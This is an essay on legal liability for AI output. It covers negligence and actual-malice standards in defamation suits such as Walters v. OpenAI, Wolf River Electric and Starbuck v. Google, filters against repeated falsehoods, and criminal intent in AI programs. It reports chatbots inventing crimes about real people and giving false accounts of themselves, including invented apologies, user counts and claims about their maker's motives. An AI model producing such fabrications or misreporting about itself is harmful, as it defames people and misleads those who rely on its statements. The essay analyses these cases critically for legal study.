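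Different people in the chain can take different precautions. A developer whose tool enhances ten million pictures a day cannot spend $5 on each, because that would come to $50 million a day. The developer also has no original scene to compare the pictures with. It could, however, run an automatic detector for garbled lettering, like the one Hu and colleagues trained. If that cost one cent per picture and caught only one damaging alteration in twenty, it would still prevent 50 cents of expected loss per picture. On these figures, both the developer and the press office would be careless not to take the precautions available to each.

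Judges seldom do such calculations. Nobody knows the probability that a given model will libel a given person, and a reputation has no market price. In defamation cases, courts often measure care by what the profession normally does. Hand distrusted that measure. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not then supply radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

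### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Georgia law gives more weight to professional custom than Hand did, which mattered in one of the first rulings on whether a developer was negligent over a fabrication by its AI tool. Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Washington state's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigations. Frederick Riehl, a friend of Walters who edited AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint.

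OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony. Riehl first pasted in passages of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new session and entered only a link to the document. The output stated that the program had no internet access and could not read documents, which was correct, since the version he was using was offline and had little information about events after 2021. When Riehl entered the link again, the output summarized a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he tried a third time, the output identified the treasurer as Mark Walters.

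Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters and received one. The program then generated an entire complaint, in which the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of embezzling money and manipulating bank statements to hide it. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the lawsuit did not exist. Riehl found no news reports of it, and the case number belonged to an unrelated suit. Gottlieb then told him by phone that none of it had happened. All this took about an hour and a half, and Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

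OpenAI had warned users about such errors at login, in its terms of use, and in a line under the text box stating that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl testified that he had previously received "flat-out fictional" answers.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

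Her first ground was that the output was not defamatory. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the judge relied on the disclaimers, the program's earlier message that it could not open the link, and Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false. But the evidence about Riehl was mixed. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes his testimony that the text was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl's business partner also thought the accusation might be true. A judge who decides a case without a trial is supposed to read the evidence in favour of the party who wants a trial, so this ground looks the most open to challenge.

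The second ground was fault. A publisher in Georgia is negligent if it falls short of what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience of the profession would do. Walters offered no evidence of what that standard required or that OpenAI had fallen short of it. His lawyer, John Monroe, wrote that OpenAI had not argued that it was careful, although OpenAI's memorandum had a section arguing that it was. OpenAI's expert, whom Walters did not rebut, testified that every major language model produces false statements and that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing them. The judge also classed Walters as a public figure on gun rights, which meant that he had to prove actual malice. He could not do so because he had not proved even negligence.

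The last ground was damage. Walters conceded in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. The law sometimes presumes damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but the judge held that his concession defeated any such presumption. Georgia allows punitive damages for libel only to claimants who first ask for a correction, and Walters had not asked. Monroe had argued that a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth.

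### Why the judge called it strict liability

Walters's main negligence argument was that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT at all. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that Monroe argued a prudent person would not "unleash" on the public a system that makes up false statements about others. The judge replied that every publisher knows it can make mistakes. If releasing a fallible system were negligent, OpenAI would be liable for every false output, however hard it had worked to prevent them. Such a rule, she wrote, "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because it would not refer to any standard of skill and care.

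The judge was right about the argument as Monroe put it. Negligence law can condemn an activity outright if its risks outweigh all its benefits, but Walters did not try to show that about ChatGPT. He could have argued more narrowly that OpenAI should have made the program refuse every time it was asked to summarize a link, since it had correctly reported that it could not open links and then, moments later, produced a summary of one. An expert witness could have estimated what this change would have cost OpenAI and how many false summaries it would have prevented. That would have been an ordinary argument about a precaution, which Hand's formula weighs against the risk. Nobody made that argument, so the ruling does not exclude it.

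Eric Goldman, a law professor who thought Walters should never have sued, still saw problems with the court's reasoning. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he observed that a firm as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not. As with the tugs without radios, an industry's custom may itself fall short of reasonable care. When Riehl typed his prompts in 2023, commercial chatbots had been on the market for only a few months, and their makers had hardly had time to develop customs that deserved a court's deference.

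The other criticism concerns the disclaimers. Goldman pointed out that if general warnings are enough to stop a statement from being defamatory, lawsuits of this kind can no longer succeed. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting it may not be true. In July 2026 the lawyer Nataly Tedone, writing on the British media-law blog Inforrm, accepted the result on its facts but doubted that courts would keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. The Hamm judges already took a different view from the Georgia court, because they thought many consumers trust a chatbot more than a person.

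The ruling also has limited authority. It comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and it concerns one reader who caught the mistake the same day.

### Wolf River Electric and other pending cases

Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim. On 2 September 2024 its employees found that Google was displaying AI-generated text saying that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms in 2022, but never Wolf River. According to the company's *Summons* (2025) and the attached complaint, none of the four sources Google listed reported such a lawsuit, and two of them, the attorney general's announcement and a local news story about it, did not mention the company.

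Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Depending on which suggestion a person chose, the generated answer dated the lawsuit to 2022 or to March 2024, or implied that the company had been part of settlements that returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* lists several cancelled deals from March 2025. One customer withdrew from a $39,680 contract and another from a $150,000 one, both citing what they had found on Google. A non-profit dropped projects worth $174,044 because of the supposed lawsuits. Wolf River's chief executive reported that competitors brought up the false claim in sales meetings.

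Most of the problems that defeated Walters are absent here. The customers believed the text and acted on it. Wolf River appears to be a private company for legal purposes, so it should only have to prove negligence. PPC Land reports that users saw the disclaimer only if they clicked "Show more", and that it called generative AI experimental without warning that the text might be false.

Wolf River must still show what a reasonable operator would have done. Such an operator might have used a program that checks whether the cited pages name the accused company. The program would have found no mention of Wolf River in the attorney general's announcement. The Munich judges reasoned similarly when they held that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it. Google could reply that filtering overviews this way would also block true statements, because a page may refer to a company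 by another name.

The size of the damage is another weak point in Wolf River's claim. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. PPC Land counts $388,000 in terminated contracts backed by names and correspondence, less than 2 per cent of the 2024 figure. A court could well find Google negligent and still award only a small part of the claim.

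No court has yet ruled on those questions. Google moved the case from state to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline, having waited almost three months after receiving a letter that put the losses at $24.7 million. That order, the latest reported ruling, decided only which court would hear the dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, judges the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because of the documented losses.

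Claimants whom a court treats as public figures must prove more than carelessness. That rule may apply to James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not say so. The details seem to belong to the prisoner whom Keene befriended for the FBI. A federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's suit proceed in September 2026. The rule may also apply to the activist Robby Starbuck, whose suit against Google survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

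### The person who passes it on

If Riehl had published the embezzlement story, the warnings that protected OpenAI would have counted against him. He had read that the program could be wrong about people, had seen it invent things before, and could have settled the matter with one phone call to somebody he knew. Under Hand's test, that call was a very small burden compared with a likely and serious loss. He took that precaution, which is a fair indication of what a reasonable editor does.

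A month after the ruling, AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, concluded more generally that if a chatbot libels someone in answer to a journalist's question, that person has little chance of winning against the chatbot's maker, but a better one against a newspaper that prints the libel. AEI considered this sound policy because it encourages developers to reduce errors and warn about them.

The older law of libel supports the same division. Someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible as the person who first made it. Many American courts make an exception for newspapers that reprint a report from a reputable news agency without checking it, unless they had reason to doubt it. A newspaper would struggle to apply that exception to a chatbot, because the developer warns on the same screen that the chatbot can make mistakes. If the reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times*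 bought from a syndicate had libelled someone, the newspaper would have had a better argument for the exception.

Some republishers have no editor reading the text. PPC Land describes a case that the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning brought against Microsoft and an Indian news outlet. The outlet had used a chatbot to produce an article that falsely claimed Fanning faced trial for sexual misconduct, and Microsoft's MSN portal carried it with his photograph. Microsoft had not prompted a chatbot itself. Whether it was careless would depend on how it chose its suppliers and whether it had any check for articles that accuse named people of crimes.

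AEI's division of responsibility works when the tool's output reaches the public through a professional. Wolf River's customers got the false text directly from Google, and nobody would expect a homeowner shopping for solar panels to check a lawsuit register before believing it. If Google could rely on its disclaimer in that case, Wolf River would have no one to recover from, because its customers owe it no duty to check.

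### Whether a known error rate raises or lowers the standard

Users generally owe more care when they know that a tool makes mistakes, because they can foresee the risk. Courts have taken this view of lawyers who file citations that a chatbot invented. A user who can point to a very low error rate has a reasonable argument for checking less. With the earlier figures of $5 per check and a possible loss of $100,000, checking costs more than it saves if the tool makes fewer than one damaging error in 20,000 pictures.

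An average error rate can mislead because errors cluster on obscure subjects and in small lettering. A tool that does damage once in a million pictures overall might do it once in 500 pictures with a slogan in the background. The possible loss also varies. If a false accusation of a crime would cost its victim $1 million, the same $5 check breaks even at one error in 200,000. A reasonable publisher would therefore let most enhanced landscapes through and carefully check every sentence that accuses a named person of something.

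By contrast, the developer's position weakens as the tools improve. In 2023 a chatbot's maker could plausibly argue that no sensible reader took its output as fact, but a firm that advertises its model's accuracy will find it harder to rely on a disclaimer in small print. A user who trusts an accurate model without checking may no longer be careless. When one of the model's rare errors does harm, the victim's best remaining argument will be that the developer could have caught it more easily than anyone else.

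## Knowledge and recklessness: what a company knew

James Keene, whom Google's AI Overviews allegedly described as a convicted murderer, cannot win by proving that Google was careless, because American courts require claimants they treat as public figures to prove actual malice. Despite the name, actual malice has nothing to do with spite. A publisher who prints a story he knows to be false about a senator has it even if he bears her no ill will, but he does not have it if he makes an honest mistake, even if he detests her. Under *Gertz*, private claimants must also prove actual malice on matters of public concern to get punitive damages, or damages that a court presumes without evidence of loss.

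Recklessness also depends on what the publisher actually thought. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the publisher in fact had serious doubts about the truth of the story, not just that a sensible person would have had them. Publishers rarely admit to such doubts, so courts infer them from signs such as an invented source, a wildly improbable story or an ignored warning. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases.

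The test assumes that somebody read the statement before it was published and either believed or doubted it. A chatbot writes its answer after the user asks, and no employee reads it first. If that ruled out liability, a public figure could sue over a lie in a newspaper but never over the same false statement from a chatbot. The alternative is to find somebody whose earlier knowledge can count as fault for the later statement.

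### Who could have known

An AI program sometimes corrects a false statement when a user challenges it, but the correction is weak evidence that the program knew the truth all along. In August 2025 Google's Gemma chatbot generated false accusations of sexual abuse against the activist Robby Starbuck and, under further questioning, text stating that it had fabricated them. A sceptical question makes a retraction a likely continuation whether or not the original statement was false. A program is also not a legal person, so its knowledge could not count. *Defamation by AI* (2026) starts from the premise that algorithms cannot know that a statement is false, and moves the inquiry to developers, deployers and users. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) draws a more useful lesson from such corrections. If a program can find its errors when asked, its developer could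 make it recheck its answers automatically. That argument is about careful design, so it supports a claim in negligence rather than one based on knowledge.

Engineers know how often the system invents claims, but they usually know nothing about the people those claims will describe. The employee who knows that a particular claim is false is more likely to be the one who read the victim's complaint, perhaps a support worker or a company lawyer, who may have no power to change the system.

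Courts can apply the test more easily to a user who publishes the output, because that person has read it. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* found that Frederick Riehl, the editor, had not believed the embezzlement story, and a phone call confirmed that it was false. If he had published the story before the call, a court would have had to ask how seriously he doubted it, while publishing it afterwards would clearly have been actual malice. Most cases will fall in between, and Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that courts have not settled what counts as actual malice when somebody republishes a chatbot's fabrication.

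### Adding up what employees know

A company can know things only through people. Courts in common-law countries usually treat it as knowing whatever an employee learns on the job that concerns the employee's duties. If a depot manager hears that a lorry's brakes have failed, the haulage firm knows it too, even if the directors don't. Under that rule, Google would know whatever its lawyers read in a letter of complaint.

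American libel law is narrower where it requires actual malice. In *Sullivan*, the *New York Times* had printed an advertisement containing errors about the police in Alabama, and reports in the newspaper's files contradicted it. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. The claimant had to show that the people there who were responsible for publishing it had the required state of mind.

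Large firms raise a further difficulty, because different employees may each know only some of the relevant facts. Suppose a lawyer at an AI company reads a letter proving that a politician has never been arrested. An engineer who hasn't seen the letter notices in a log that the chatbot keeps describing her arrest, and assumes it happened. Both are honest, but together they have enough information to realise that the company is publishing a falsehood.

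In *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), an English court refused to combine what an agent and a property owner each knew to establish fraud. The estate agent had assured a buyer that any building society would lend money on a bungalow. The owner knew the bungalow had serious structural faults but did not know what the agent had said. The judge, Patrick Devlin, found no fraud, reasoning that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one.

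American courts have disagreed about whether a company knows the sum of what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that the law required. The federal appeals court in Boston approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims, because a company could then be liable for fraud even if nobody in it had a guilty mind.

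The Boston approach rightly prevents a firm that divides its work finely from knowing less than a sole trader who does everything himself. It also removes a reason for keeping lawyers and engineers apart. But it fits a duty to file a report better than it fits an accusation of dishonesty. In an organisation with a hundred thousand employees, somebody will usually have the document that contradicts a given statement, so adding up what employees know would bring the standard close to strict liability. The *Sullivan* ruling on the newspaper's files comes close to rejecting the method for libel.

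A firm that keeps complaints from reaching anyone who could act on them still risks being found at fault. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper received tape recordings relevant to its story from a candidate for judicial office, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but that purposely avoiding the truth can.

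### *Starbuck v. Google*

On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court issued the most detailed American ruling on how these principles apply to a chatbot's maker. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had sued Google in October 2025. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), describes two periods of false output and several warnings to Google.

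In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and citing articles that did not exist. On 13 December he posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard and knew two engineers who worked on it, contacted him the same day and asked for details by email. On 22 February 2024 he posted again and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director responsible for Bard, who then followed his account. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

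Starbuck also sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came later, between 14 August and 17 October. They include invented claims of sexual assault, a criminal record, a shooting, and participation in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to anyone else, or actual malice. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in his favour, and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Federal courts apply a stricter test, requiring a plausible claim. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*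 (2026), a discussion between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

On actual malice, Adams repeated the rule that Starbuck must eventually prove that the individuals responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. She said he might do so by showing that the letters identified the same false claims he is suing over and reached the people who police the output of Google's AI tools, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers. Adams answered that running an AI system is a team effort, that hardly any case law deals with this situation, and that she could not rule out the legal department being among those responsible. She left the rule unchanged and postponed deciding whom it covers.

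The letters are the strongest part of Starbuck's case but also the least certain, because neither side put them before the court and Adams did not know what they contained. If they complained about invented sexual accusations, the output of 14 August repeated a falsehood that Google's lawyers had read about days earlier. If they mentioned only Richard Spencer, Google had been warned that its systems invented things about Starbuck, but not about these accusations. The posts on X have the same weakness, since they concerned Bard. Adams did not discard them, partly because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, its newer AI system, and the two might share a flaw.

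It is also unclear who saw the statements. Starbuck describes a woman who asked him about the assault accusations and a stranger who believed he had joined the riot, but names neither. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's argument that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate. If he or his lawyers typed the questions that produced most of the 22 statements, those answers reached nobody who could think less of him. Adams left that question to be decided on the evidence, along with the wording and prominence of any disclaimers. She did not rule on whether AI output can be defamatory or whether Starbuck is a public figure, because Google had accepted both points for the purposes of its motion.

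Her decision therefore only allows the case to go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Starbuck must still prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Claims Journal suggested that the ruling could make Google liable for Bard's remarks about Spencer and its arguments for Starbuck's execution, but the opinion treats those statements as background, and Starbuck is not suing over them.

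### What a chatbot's confession is worth

Starbuck also makes a far more serious allegation, that Google built its AI to harm him. The complaint relies partly on text that Gemini produced "when probed", saying that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people with whom its executives disagree politically. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the text, but Adams declined to assume so. She thought it possible that the system could examine its own programming and had accurately reported what it found. "Sensational as that theory may be", she wrote, she would not disregard it before discovery.

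A model could repeat something true about its design if the information were in its training data, its standing instructions or a document it could open. If a user gets a chatbot to reproduce its instructions, an investigator can compare the text with the developer's file. Executives' motives are unlikely to be in any of those places. Without such a source, the model describes its maker by continuing the text plausibly, as it does when it writes a court citation. A user who repeatedly asks whether political bias explains a string of false accusations has already suggested most of the answer. A language model also ordinarily cannot read its own numerical settings and work out why somebody chose them.

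Starbuck's own complaint gives good reasons to distrust what Google's chatbots say. When he asked Bard in 2023 whether it had lied about him, it listed its falsehoods and added that Google had apologised to him, which Google had not done. When Gemma retracted the sexual accusations, it claimed that the same imaginary women had accused him of mistreating them at work. The complaint nevertheless relies on a chatbot's statement that "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" had received false information about him. Google pointed out that it was inconsistent to call the system a habitual fabricator and then trust its figures. Adams thought the system might have tracked its users and counted them correctly, and inferred from the number that other people had seen the 22 statements.

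In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, Volokh calls the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of the facts at all. Courts let claimants use an employee's statements against a company because employees can learn things at work and speak about them. A chatbot's output about its maker has no comparable basis unless somebody can identify where the information came from. Volokh takes much more seriously the allegation that human executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods. If they did and Google kept publishing them, he thinks that might be enough for actual malice.

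The complaint's best evidence for bias is that Bard generated arguments for executing Starbuck but refused a similar request about "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Others can repeat this comparison, and it does not depend on the program's account of itself. One pair of prompts proves little, since a filter might recognise a famous politician's initials and miss a less famous activist. A proper test would put identical requests about many people of similar prominence, on the left and the right, to the same version many times. Even a consistent difference would not show whether anyone had wanted it or it had come from the training data. Internal instructions, test results and emails could settle that, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

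### Knowing about errors and knowing about one error

Every developer knows that its models make false statements, as every editor knows that some of next year's stories will be wrong. Courts do not treat this general awareness as knowledge that a particular story is false. Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* proposes treating a company as having knowledge once it has received actual notice that its software is producing a particular false claim and has refused to act.

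The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the example of a man, R.R., who tells an AI company that its program has attributed invented quotations about him to real publications and reported a federal prosecution that never took place. An employee can check both points with a few searches. Without retraining the model, the company can then add the false claim to a list, and a separate program can check each new answer against it before the user sees the answer. Volokh argues that if the company does not do this fairly promptly, it continues to publish the claim knowing that it is false, or at least recklessly.

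Volokh compares the company to a bookseller who keeps selling a book after learning it contains a libel, and to a reporter who publishes a story without checking it after its subject calls to deny it. He makes an exception for real disputes. If the program accurately reports a credible newspaper's accusation, a denial alone shouldn't oblige the company to investigate the accusation.

The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes stricter conditions. Victims would have to supply the exact prompt and output, explain why the claim is false, and show concrete harm. Its proposal would also release the company if the user had asked for the accusation or supplied it in the prompt. Requiring an explanation is reasonable because an employee needs something to check. The exact prompt is harder to justify, because victims often hear about a false answer from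 somebody else, as Starbuck says he did, and the next person will ask a different question.

A company can know more than that its program makes errors, even if nobody has told it about a particular false claim. Suppose its tests show that when users ask which crimes a little-known person has committed, a third of the program's answers include an invented crime. The company has never heard of the next victim, but it knows that any such answer is quite likely to be false. A newspaper that printed stories from an informant with that record could hardly deny having had serious doubts about them. Volokh's approach is cautious in requiring a complaint first, and a claimant with test results like these would have a good argument that no complaint should be needed. The argument would fail if the error rate were one in a million.

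### Blocking one claim in all its wordings

A notice is of little use if the company cannot suppress the content it describes. In Starbuck's list, the riot accusation appears four times in thirteen days, and the sexual accusations return with different invented names, imaginary articles and numbers of accusers. A filter for the exact words of the first accusation would have missed most of the others.

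A filter could instead block any answer that mentions Starbuck close to the word "riot". That would catch most rewordings, but it would also block a true report that he is suing Google because its AI falsely placed him at the riot. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT had an even blunter filter, which cut off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, both of whom ChatGPT had earlier falsely accused of wrongdoing. Such a filter prevents the libel but also removes the person from the answers altogether, and a politician might want that in order to hide something.

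A second language model can judge whether an answer asserts that Starbuck took part in the riot, however it is phrased, instead of looking for particular words, and let through a sentence that denies it. This checker will make mistakes too. If the program would otherwise repeat a falsehood 10,000 times a month and the checker stops 95 per cent of the repetitions, 500 still reach users. Volokh accepts this because he would require only reasonable steps. The victims of those 500 answers could not prove recklessness, although a German court could still order the company to stop.

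Comparing meanings does not help with a new accusation. A company told that Starbuck was not at the riot does not learn from this whether he once shot a man in the leg. But after several complaints about different fabrications, it has reason to doubt any crime the program attributes to him. It could then replace its list of forbidden claims with a rule that the program may accuse him of a crime only if a second check finds a real source that reports it. Rewording an accusation would not get around this rule, because the check depends on the evidence. The check would have to read the source as well as find it, or it would let through citations like the Wikipedia one in Keene's complaint.

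Where the program runs also matters, because anyone can download Gemma models and run them on their own machines, where a filter on Google's servers has no effect. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority requiring that explanation in a complaint, but Starbuck will probably need one by trial.

Keene's allegations are a simpler test. Bot Mutiny reports that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that he says Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error. Some of the further statements listed in his amended complaint of October 2026 are new, such as one calling him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and would be hard to catch because Keene really did go to prison. But an overview in May 2025 allegedly described him as serving "a life sentence without parole", and another allegedly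 used the same words in June 2026. Even a crude filter for that phrase in answers about Keene should have stopped the second one. If he can prove that he complained, that Google apologised and that the statement was repeated, the remaining question is what Google did in the year between the two answers.

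## Criminal law and the guilty mind

If James Keene wins his case, Google will owe him money. A criminal conviction, by contrast, can send a person to prison and publicly mark them as a wrongdoer, so most serious crimes require more than a harmful result. The prosecution must prove a prohibited act, such as taking somebody's property, and a guilty mind, which lawyers call mens rea. It must normally prove both beyond reasonable doubt.

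Joseph Morissette went hunting on a US Air Force bombing range, found spent bomb casings that had lain rusting for years, and sold them as scrap for $84. A jury convicted him of stealing government property after the trial judge refused to let him argue that he had thought the casings were abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), holding that the crime required a guilty mind even though the statute did not mention one. Jurors must infer a defendant's intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

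Usually the same person commits the act and has the guilty mind, but the law can also combine one person's act with another's guilty mind. If a man hands a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine, he is guilty of murder even though she gave the injection. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent.

AI tools create a harder problem, because there may be no guilty mind behind the act. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who police said had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use the case to warn that when a complex system fails, liability may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control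 that person had. Someone who posts a picture that an AI tool has altered is often in a similar position, as the last human involved.

### Aim, means and side effect

Intent in criminal law has several forms. A person has direct intent when they act in order to bring about a result, even if they do not enjoy it or expect to succeed. A man who fires at an enemy from so far away that he will almost certainly miss still intends to kill, and if the shot kills the enemy, he is guilty of murder.

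Means-end intent covers the steps a person has to take to reach a goal. In the English case *R v Smith* (1960), a man offered a mayor a bribe to expose him as corrupt. The man was guilty despite his honest purpose, because corrupting an official was the means he had chosen.

Oblique intent covers side effects. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He has nothing against the passengers but knows they will die if his plan works. The House of Lords held in *R v Woollin* (1998) that jurors may find intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. American criminal codes usually call this state of mind knowledge.

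The philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested telling a means from a side effect by asking whether the person would have failed if the result had not come about. The bomber's plan would still succeed if every passenger survived, so the deaths are a side effect. The briber's plan fails if the mayor refuses the money, so the corruption is a means.

*Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton, 2020) adapts common-law ideas of intent to programs that learn their own way of reaching a goal. Ashton wants engineers to be able to check that a program will not set out to do something illegal, and prosecutors to be able to establish afterwards whether it did. He uses words such as "desire" and "know", but ties them to things an engineer can inspect.

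Under Ashton's definition, a program directly intends a result if it chooses an action that can foreseeably cause the result, and it desires or aims at that result. He infers desire from the program's value function, which estimates the total future score the program can expect from each situation. His example is a delivery drone crossing a city from the bottom left to the top right of a three-by-three grid, where the middle square is a no-fly zone. A straight move loses 1 point and a diagonal move loses about 1.4, so the route through the middle loses 2.8 points and the best route around it loses 3.4. If investigators find the drone in the middle square, they can look up the total loss it expected at the start. An expected loss of 2.8 means the drone had planned to cross the zone, and therefore intended to. If the figure is 3.4, it had planned to go round and the wind blew it in.

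Oblique intent, in Ashton's version, requires that the program already intends some result by its action. It also obliquely intends a further result if it knows that one of three things is almost certainly true:

- the action also causes the further result;
- the action causes the further result, which in turn causes the intended one;
- the intended result causes the further one.

The middle case is means-end intent, which English courts would treat as direct intent. Ashton also defines conditional intent, where a program aims at one result if a condition holds and at another if it does not. For example, a drone that crosses the no-fly zone only in rain has conditional intent to cross it.

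These definitions give different answers for a tool that smears the slogan on a T-shirt while sharpening a photograph. The tool certainly causes the smear, but whether it aimed at the smear depends on how the developer scored it in training. If the score rewarded only sharpness and realism, removing the slogan did not raise it, so there was no direct intent. If the developer had rewarded pictures without political messages, both the tool and the developer would have intended the removal. If that tool left brand names alone, it would have had a conditional intent to blur political slogans before anybody uploaded a picture.

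Means-end intent would require a more elaborate tool, such as an AI agent that plans its edits. If a user asks the agent to make the picture suitable for a ministry's website, and it lists the slogan among the things to clean up, then removing the slogan is a step towards the picture the user requested. Similarly, a press officer who erases a slogan only to spare the minister embarrassment intends to erase it, even if she has no view on its politics.

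Oblique intent seems the closest fit, because the smear is a by-product of sharpening. But it requires that the smear be almost certain and that the defendant know this. An ordinary enhancement tool does not predict its own mistakes, so it fails this test even if it garbles 99 small slogans out of 100. A press officer who has watched it garble those 99 and then gives it another picture with a small slogan knows the damage is almost certain, so she obliquely intends it even if she only wants a sharper photograph.

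Ashton acknowledges that many successful programs respond to their current situation without predicting what will follow. If courts consider only what a program predicted, some designs could never be found to intend to break any law, which might also protect their owners from prosecution. He thinks the alternative is to judge such programs by an objective standard. Even then, a finding that a program met the definition of intent would not make anybody guilty. It would show the developer what to fix and might be evidence of what the developer knew.

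### The bot that bought ecstasy

In 2014 the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper for an exhibition in Switzerland. Every week it received $100 in bitcoin, bought one random item from a marketplace on the hidden part of the internet, and had it sent to the gallery. According to *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019), the purchases included fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. The public prosecutor seized the program along with the pills but dropped the case three months later, reasoning that public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the drugs. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) reports that the artists got everything back except the ecstasy.

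The program picked its purchases at random, without targeting drugs, and none of the artists chose the pills, though they did choose the marketplace. Suppose that one listing in five there was for drugs. Each purchase then had a 20 per cent chance of being drugs, but the chance of at least one drug purchase in twelve weekly purchases was 93 per cent. Repetition can turn an ordinary risk into something close to a virtual certainty, and artists who understood this could hardly call the pills an accident.

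In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy proposed the best-known scheme for such cases. Its three models treat the AI as somebody's instrument, as a source of foreseeable consequences, or as an offender itself. He maintains in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* that all three work within the current definitions of criminal law.

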